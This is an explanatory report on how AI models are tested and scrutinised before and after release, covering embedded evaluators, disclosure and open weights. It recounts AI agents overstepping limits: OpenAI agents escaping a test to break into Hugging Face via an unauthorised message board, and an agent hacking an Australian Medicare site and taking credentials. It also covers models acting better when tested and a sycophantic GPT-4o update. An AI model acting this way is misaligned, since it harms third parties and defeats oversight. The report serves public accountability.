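The trial is weak evidence about today's models. It used models available in mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the researchers published their results in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which Cai and colleagues found better than human specialists at planning a protein-design exercise, came out after the trial ended. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist might benefit more from a model, because she could carry out its advice and recognise its mistakes.

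A trial like this also takes too long to run before every release, so developers rely mostly on quicker tests, which measure what a model can do rather than what people achieve with it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained test versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do with the downloaded weights. METR reviewed the method and later published its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

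### Releases that tests changed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Its security researchers had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

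In an outside test, the UK AI Security Institute measured whether Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The decision resembles managed access to a hazardous biological tool. The danger lay in one field, Anthropic knew which specialists to ask, and the people who could reduce the risk also had the most to gain from early access.

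OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first time it had given a model that rating, and it began the release two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

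The British institute tested Astra before release with the filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked systems outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The attacks took place entirely in a simulation. The institute reported these figures on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the public could not consider them before the release began.

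On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its testers authorised it to do. This is a stronger intervention than the other two, because OpenAI withheld the whole model. It is also the hardest to check, because the tests were internal. OpenAI was already under pressure over other incidents with its agents, which may have made it more cautious.

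In all three cases, the developer made the decision. The cases show that a company can choose to give up or postpone revenue because of test results, but not what would happen if outside testers thought a model was too dangerous and the company disagreed.

### What testers may miss

Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement.

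METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models. A developer that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating, and METR would then have to wait for the public release to test the model.

This dependence has not stopped METR from criticising a partner. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access. That speaks well of both organisations, but another developer might respond differently.

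A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good behaviour in the test shows little about how it will behave elsewhere. More realistic tests help only until the model learns to recognise them too.

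Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company are more useful here because they do not depend on an artificial scenario. Testers can also look at how the model's behaviour changed during training. Customer access to the model provides neither kind of information, so testers have to ask the developer for both.

Apollo Research's other two reasons concern the period before release, when a company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months. Safety then depends on how well the company supervises the model. Testers who see only the model cannot tell whether anyone is monitoring it or would respond to a warning.

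### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a pre-release test of how well they could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to keep them isolated. METR's later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

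A review at release could not have prevented this, because a safety test had already caused the harm. METR had warned of the general problem in January 2025, in a post titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". To find out whether a model is good at hacking, a developer has to let it try, so the safety of the test depends on the barriers around it.

OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR and Redwood Research, so readers could compare the reports. Without the outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved and why, but the investigators became involved only after the attack.

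ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a later wave of admissions about similar incidents, one of which involved an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but the claim has not yet been tested in court.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

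On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of embedded assessment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about how to use it. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its safety commitments as well as whether a model is dangerous, which addresses the main weakness of testing a finished model.

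Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and agreed terms with them.

Companies have secrets to protect, and outside organisations can be a weak point in their security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several rival companies would be a more attractive target.

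The same facts can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

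### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six have learned.

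METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. If METR thinks Anthropic has made it remove too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the information.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
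- At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.
- At the third, where METR is so far the only group, they have similar publication rights and an employee's access.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The restriction on publishing is easier to defend for this subject than for others, because a careless report could help someone make a weapon. But the approval rule would also let Anthropic block criticism that contained nothing hazardous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents METR's right to publish as part of being publicly accountable. The company has told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio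 more freedom after the review.

### What deep access produced

METR had already been working with Anthropic's confidential data for two months when the company announced the embedded team. That project was separate from the new commitment, but it is the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new models.

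METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought AI's own contribution was the most likely reason for much of the speedup. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR cautioned that the result might not apply to less clearly defined work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But unlike Anthropic, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated how quickly development was accelerating, which an outsider with only that version would have struggled to notice.

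The public could see only part of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but said readers had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

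Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was behind the acceleration would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic commercially. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence it covers, so the public has to rely partly on trust, even if the company is honest and the evaluator is capable.

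### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. A team of six will spend four months on this.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
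- **Transluce** will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour over six weeks.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful tasks, but critics pointed out that the terms give far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that nobody could read the company's internal messages on Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence may hesitate.

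OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Balesni and two colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, so they are not neutral, but the published terms support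 their main complaint.

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate, agreed task for each organisation |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records; no internal Slack |
| Contact with staff | The company encourages staff to share information | Restricted; Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before talking to staff who are not pre-approved |
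| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Varies; Apollo Research will publish two reports, but Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models |

The publication terms in OpenAI's pilot are better than the access it provides. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from an OpenAI employee only after OpenAI has formally confirmed it or Apollo Research has established it independently. It can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

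Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its team will assess and under what conditions. Publishing such terms at the start is valuable because readers can later tell what an evaluator had no chance to find. OpenAI and Transluce also hope to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.

### Progress by December

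By early December 2026, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI had. Apollo Research's four months will run into 2027, so its full results are still some way off. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Access and resources can be judged from the published terms, but the influence of the findings will become clear only when an evaluator objects to something the company wants to do.

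Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside checks on their safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The White House statement did not mention any power to delay a release.

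## What public use and outside critics find in general-purpose models

Even evaluators who work inside a company can test only a tiny fraction of what customers will ask its model to do. After release, millions of people use the model for their own purposes, and some find failures that no reviewer thought to look for. But outsiders can report only the failures they can see. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in Australia knew until OpenAI sent an email in September.

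### The case for learning from release

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing a model, watching how people use it, fixing what goes wrong and applying the lessons to the next release. The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example.

The argument for public use starts from the limits of testing. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it can't predict every issue. It said it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about, but relies partly on real-world use to spot subtler problems, such as a change in a model's tone, and to learn what matters most to users.

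In The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, compared user feedback on a product to outside tests of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself tens of millions of times. DeepMind could see signs of improvement in its internal measurements, but it had to test AlphaZero against a human champion or a conventional program to be sure. Hassabis said the equivalent test for a product is feedback from millions of daily users, and "there's no way around that".

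The argument for relying on user feedback is more convincing for usefulness than for safety. A user can tell whether a summary saved her time, but she may not notice that it left out a crucial warning. In the same interview, Hassabis also said that developers should try to anticipate problems. He contrasted this with social media, whose unintended consequences became clear only after some 15 years.

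Releasing a model to learn from its use also exposes people to risks they may not have agreed to take. Some of them never use the model, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects because of a chatbot's mistake. The approach is easiest to defend when the developer can see failures and reverse them quickly, and does not expect serious harm in the meantime.

### How many prompts it takes to find a failure

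Rare failures are more likely to appear in public use than in review before release because far more people are using the model. Suppose a model fails in some harmful way once in every 100,000 ordinary prompts. Before release, 50 reviewers try 200 prompts each, or 10,000 in total. If their prompts resemble ordinary use, they have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure even once (1 − 0.99999^10,000). If people send the model ten million prompts a day after release, it will fail about 100 times a day.

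If the reviewers know the field well enough to guess where the model is weak, one in every 1,000 of their prompts might trigger the failure. They could then expect to see it about ten times and would almost certainly see it at least once.

| Who tries the model | Prompts | How often it fails | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviewers using ordinary prompts | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
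| 50 reviewers who know where to look | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| The public, in one day | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Practically certain |

Supporters of public scrutiny say the example shows that hiring more reviewers is a poor way to find a rare failure that nobody has thought of. Reviewers would need to send about 300,000 ordinary prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That would take 1,500 people working at the same pace, while the public sends that many prompts in about 43 minutes.

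Supporters of specialist review can reply that knowing where to look helped more than any number of extra reviewers would have, and that it would spare 100 people a day from the failure. Experts need only trigger the failure seven times as often as ordinary users do to have about an even chance of finding it.

The public's advantage is also smaller than the table suggests, because users don't report every failure. If only one person in 100 recognises the failure and complains, the developer receives one complaint a day among thousands about other things. Someone who trusts a wrong answer about a medicine may never complain. And if a single failure could be catastrophic, encountering 100 of them in public use is not an advantage.

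A developer can limit the harm by first giving the model to 1% of its users. Those users would send 100,000 prompts a day in this example, and the failure would have a 95% chance of occurring within three days. The trial works only if someone recognises the failure. OpenAI ran a small trial of its sycophantic update but drew the wrong conclusion from the results.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

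Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it.

The warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

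The company's update had good results, but a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. The company launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Those positive results partly reflected whether the model pleased users in the moment, which OpenAI had also trained it to do. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and its A/B tests also count such ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the added reward helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

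OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Within days, users were complaining about how obsequious the model had become, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many of them.

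Unlike the failure in the invented example, the sycophancy was not rare. OpenAI's testers had already noticed its effects, so a larger panel might have added little. The testers needed a clearer idea of what to look for and more influence over the launch.

The episode also counts against treating user ratings as a form of public scrutiny. Users in the trial could show that they liked an answer, but they could not use a rating to report that the model was flattering them. After the launch, people could describe the problem in their own words, post examples and compare them with other people's, and OpenAI learned more from a weekend of these complaints than from its ratings.

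Outside criticism may have improved OpenAI's explanation too. The company first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". Later that week OpenAI published a much fuller one, which included the doubts and its decision to override them. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage.

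OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. For some updates, volunteers would try the model first and give direct feedback. These promises address the mistake quite well, though outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI weighs its testers' opinions.

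### Invented references in a government report

Other failures come to light only in the work customers produce with a model. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* describes a 2025 case involving Deloitte, a consulting firm. The Australian government had hired it to review a computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that Deloitte's published report cited works that did not exist.

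Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It maintained that the errors did not affect the findings. Rudge was not satisfied, because the new version replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

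Deloitte, not OpenAI, had failed to disclose the use of AI. Language models were already well known to invent references. A review of GPT-4o before release could have measured how often it does this, but could not have found the false references in a report that nobody had written yet. Rudge, whom nobody had chosen as a reviewer, could find them only because he knew the subject and the government had published the report.

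### What outside researchers need

To assess an update, outsiders first need to know what has changed. OpenAI describes its safety tests in public system cards for major launches, but it expected the sycophantic update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It also gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. Users had to work out for themselves that the model was behaving differently. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

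Frequent changes also make research harder, because once a developer alters a model, other researchers may be unable to reproduce a fault found in the earlier version. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) mention stable model versions among the features that developers could offer to approved outside researchers, along with the ability to fine-tune a model, inspect its internals and see its training data.

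Researchers also need protection from the company whose product they are testing. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break the terms of use. Uuk and colleagues describe special research access that includes a safe harbour, which protects good-faith testers.

A safe harbour is more useful if it covers anyone who follows published rules. If the company approves each researcher, it can favour well-known institutions and turn away awkward critics, and their research begins to resemble specialist review. A company's promise also binds only that company, so a researcher whose tests affect someone else's systems could still face a lawsuit or prosecution.

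Researchers who find a failure need a way to report it in more detail than a thumbs-down, which doesn't show the developer what went wrong. A useful report includes the model's version, the prompts, the results and how often the failure recurs, so that the developer can reproduce it. Somebody at the company then has to read the report, pass it to people who can fix the problem, and tell the researcher what the company did. If the same technique works on other companies' models, those companies need to hear about it as well.

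Developers also need to share information, especially about incidents that outsiders can't see. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 possible safety measures. Reporting incidents and sharing security information received the strongest support, with 70% to 91% agreeing that this would be effective, depending on the type of risk. The figures were 62% to 87% for outside audits before release and 66% to 75% for protecting whistleblowers.

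One limitation of the survey is that those numbers reflect confidence in a well-run system, where the law requires each measure and competent regulators oversee it. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about whether companies would agree.

### The cost of late disclosure

In the Medicare case, a developer delayed reporting an incident. Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents that show how long others took to learn of the incident.

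| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent breaks into the statistics website |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the website offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |
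| September 24 | The public hears about it |

*Sources: Information Age; The Business Times for the last date.*

The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare website's server, where it retrieved internal files and statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

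OpenAI found the breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face incident in July. It notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after recording it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI writing to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly.

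While Services Australia didn't know about the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. The agency took the website offline five days after OpenAI's email. If the email had arrived on August 12 and the agency had acted as quickly, it would have taken the site offline by about August 17, almost a month sooner than it did. Its staff also had to check server activity from nearly three months before.

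OpenAI said it wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. This is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes people's time and can damage an innocent company. But OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. The email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had retrieved credentials, in a public apology quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. An early warning with later corrections would have been more useful. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

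The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in a mailbox meant for security tips. The agency's staff first rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Before then, the agency's head of information security had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A hacked organisation may want secrecy as much as the company responsible does, so a duty to inform the victim doesn't guarantee that the public will find out.

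Outside scrutiny would probably not have uncovered this incident. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Much of the evidence was in the company's own records, and no journalist or university could have searched them as OpenAI did, even with permission. OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

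OpenAI has since sped up its response. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

The company also supports compulsory reporting, which Australia says it will introduce. On November 10, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines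 and doesn't create a new duty or set a start date. Until Australia passes a law, it still depends largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

### When publishing a flaw helps attackers

In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Publication helps users protect themselves and other programmers avoid the same mistake, but attackers can also use it to break into any copy that nobody has fixed.

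Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publishing research is likely to help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Publication makes little difference to attackers who already know about a flaw, would soon discover it, or lack the skill to use it. It most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Defenders benefit if they didn't already know about the flaw, enough of them will work on it, an effective solution exists, and they can spread that solution easily.

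Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many devices install updates automatically, and a change to a website can take effect at once. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may already know about a given flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how someone with one ordinary key could work out a building's master key. The paper's author knew of no simple and completely effective defence except replacing the master-key system. Research on making a new virus can be worse, because there may be no vaccine. This is one reason specialists keep some hazardous biological findings secret.

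AI researchers borrowed the software argument during the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who copied GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosure, while OpenAI was waiting several. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code to help others develop defences. The team thought attackers could easily build such a model anyway.

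The comparison with software is weak here because a patch can't fix people's susceptibility to fake news. A tool that detects machine-written text might help, but people have to adopt it, and attackers can study it to learn how to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and its prevention, and accepted that the wider benefits of open science might still justify publication.

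How soon to publish a flaw in an AI model depends on the kind of flaw. If a certain wording gets a hosted chatbot past its safeguards, the developer can change the model for every user at once, so it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish soon afterwards. Blocking one wording may not stop others from working, however. If the model tends to flatter users or invent references, there is hardly any reason to wait, because attackers gain little from learning of the flaw and users can immediately be more careful.

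AI is also making it riskier to publish ordinary software flaws. Government security agencies warn that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks that use it, Cyber Daily reports. In October 2026, governments and companies rushed to repair a critical flaw in a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. Someone had found it with a powerful OpenAI model, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi* identifies the language as PHP and adds that several governments temporarily took their websites offline. Finding the flaw with the model helped defenders, but organisations that were slow to install the fix had less time to do so than they would have had in 2020.

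### Open weights as an aid to scrutiny

Publishing a model's weights solves several problems that outside researchers face. They can keep a fixed version, so others can repeat their results. They can study the model's internals, fine-tune it and run as many tests as their computers allow. The developer can't suspend their accounts. The scientists who protested AlphaFold 3's missing code wanted this kind of freedom.

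Even when a model's weights are open, its training data may remain secret, and the weights contain no record of how people use the model. Someone with a copy of the model that broke into the Medicare website could have studied the model's behavior, but that would not have revealed the break-in.

The case against open weights is that the developer can't take them back. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the sycophantic update if it had published the weights. The argument for iterative deployment assumes that the developer can watch how people use the model and correct it, so it is much weaker for open weights.

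In 2023, Hassabis said that open release speeds up science and gives many developers access, but also helps people who couldn't have built a powerful model and can still adapt one for harmful purposes. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about the same in-between attackers. Hassabis thought open release was acceptable at the time because the systems were not very powerful, and expected the question to become harder as they improved. It has become harder for models like those that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in 2026 because of the models' hacking abilities.

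Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by developers, that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will soon release a similar one. If every laboratory relies on this argument, all of them can release a dangerous model while each believes its own decision made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. The developers' argument is more persuasive once an equivalent model is available, because attackers then gain little from another.

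Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. If its abilities are modest, independent researchers gain a lot from the weights, and attackers gain little they couldn't get elsewhere. If it can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a single malicious user could do serious damage before researchers finished their first study. The developer could instead give researchers deep access to a fixed, hosted version and the right to publish their findings. That would preserve most of the scientific benefit and let the developer withdraw the model if necessary, but the developer would again choose who examines it.

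## Who chooses the experts and who decides what risk is acceptable

A developer that offers researchers deep access to a model usually chooses the researchers. That choice can affect the estimate of how dangerous the model is, and it can also leave a small group to decide whether everyone else should be exposed to that danger.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be is a separate task from deciding whether the risk is worth taking, and for whom. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists give a new model a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, and expect it to save 20 lives a year through better medical care. On average, the model would cause 10 deaths a year and prevent 20.

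Two people can accept the same estimates of a model's risks and benefits and still disagree about releasing it, and more research in virology would not settle their disagreement. One may want the model released because it would save lives on balance. The other may object because a single disaster would overwhelm the hospitals, or because the people at risk live in countries that would get little of the medical benefit.

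The argument that specialists have authority only over the estimate has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The likelihood and severity of a harm are matters of fact.
2. Specialists understand the evidence about those facts better than other people do.
3. Their estimates therefore deserve more weight than other people's.
4. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what people value, who benefits and who might be harmed.
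5. Specialist training gives nobody the right to settle those matters for others.
6. So the people affected, or representatives who answer to them, should decide whether to accept the risk.

The second premise is weaker for harms with little history, such as loss of control over an AI system. The fifth premise applies even to ethicists, who think about such trade-offs for a living and whom DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold 2. They can clarify the arguments, but they can't consent to a risk on someone else's behalf.

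Critics mostly dispute the first premise, because estimating risk already involves value judgements. Someone has to choose which harms to count, over how many years, and how much evidence justifies a warning. A tester who reports a danger after one suspicious result in ten will raise more false alarms than a tester who waits for five, but will miss fewer real dangers. The better rule depends on which mistake is worse, which is partly a value judgement.

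Defenders of the argument can reply that the public needs the estimates anyway. A voter who doesn't know whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million can't sensibly decide whether to accept it. Specialists can also state their choices openly and show how different choices would change the result. The criticism is a good reason to demand that openness, but it doesn't make an amateur's estimate as good as a virologist's.

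### How far public participation should go

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) set out the best-known case for limiting public participation in technical decisions. They argue that a government risks "technological paralysis" if it refers technical questions to the widest possible vote, and popular opposition if it relies only on experts.

Collins and Evans think earlier scholars solved the "problem of legitimacy" by showing that useful knowledge extends beyond people with scientific qualifications. But those scholars gave no reason to limit who counts as an expert, which is the "problem of extension". Collins and Evans would include people whose experience has given them specialist knowledge, with or without a degree. They call these people experience-based experts and reject the phrase "lay expertise", because such people are found in small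 specialist groups and not throughout the population.

In AI, this would give a say in the technical assessment to a fraud investigator who has spent years listening to cloned voices, even if she has never trained a model, but not to everybody who uses a chatbot. Collins and Evans separate expertise from political rights, so other citizens would still have a say in the political decision. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same research programme, likewise examines what entitles citizens to intervene in the "technical phase" of a public decision.

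Collins and Evans addressed an academic problem and admitted that the practical problem was usually the reverse. They wrote that the most pressing work was to stop qualified experts from making pronouncements "curtained with secrecy". Confidential reviews of AI models raise the same concern, so Collins and Evans's theory gives developers less support than it might seem to.

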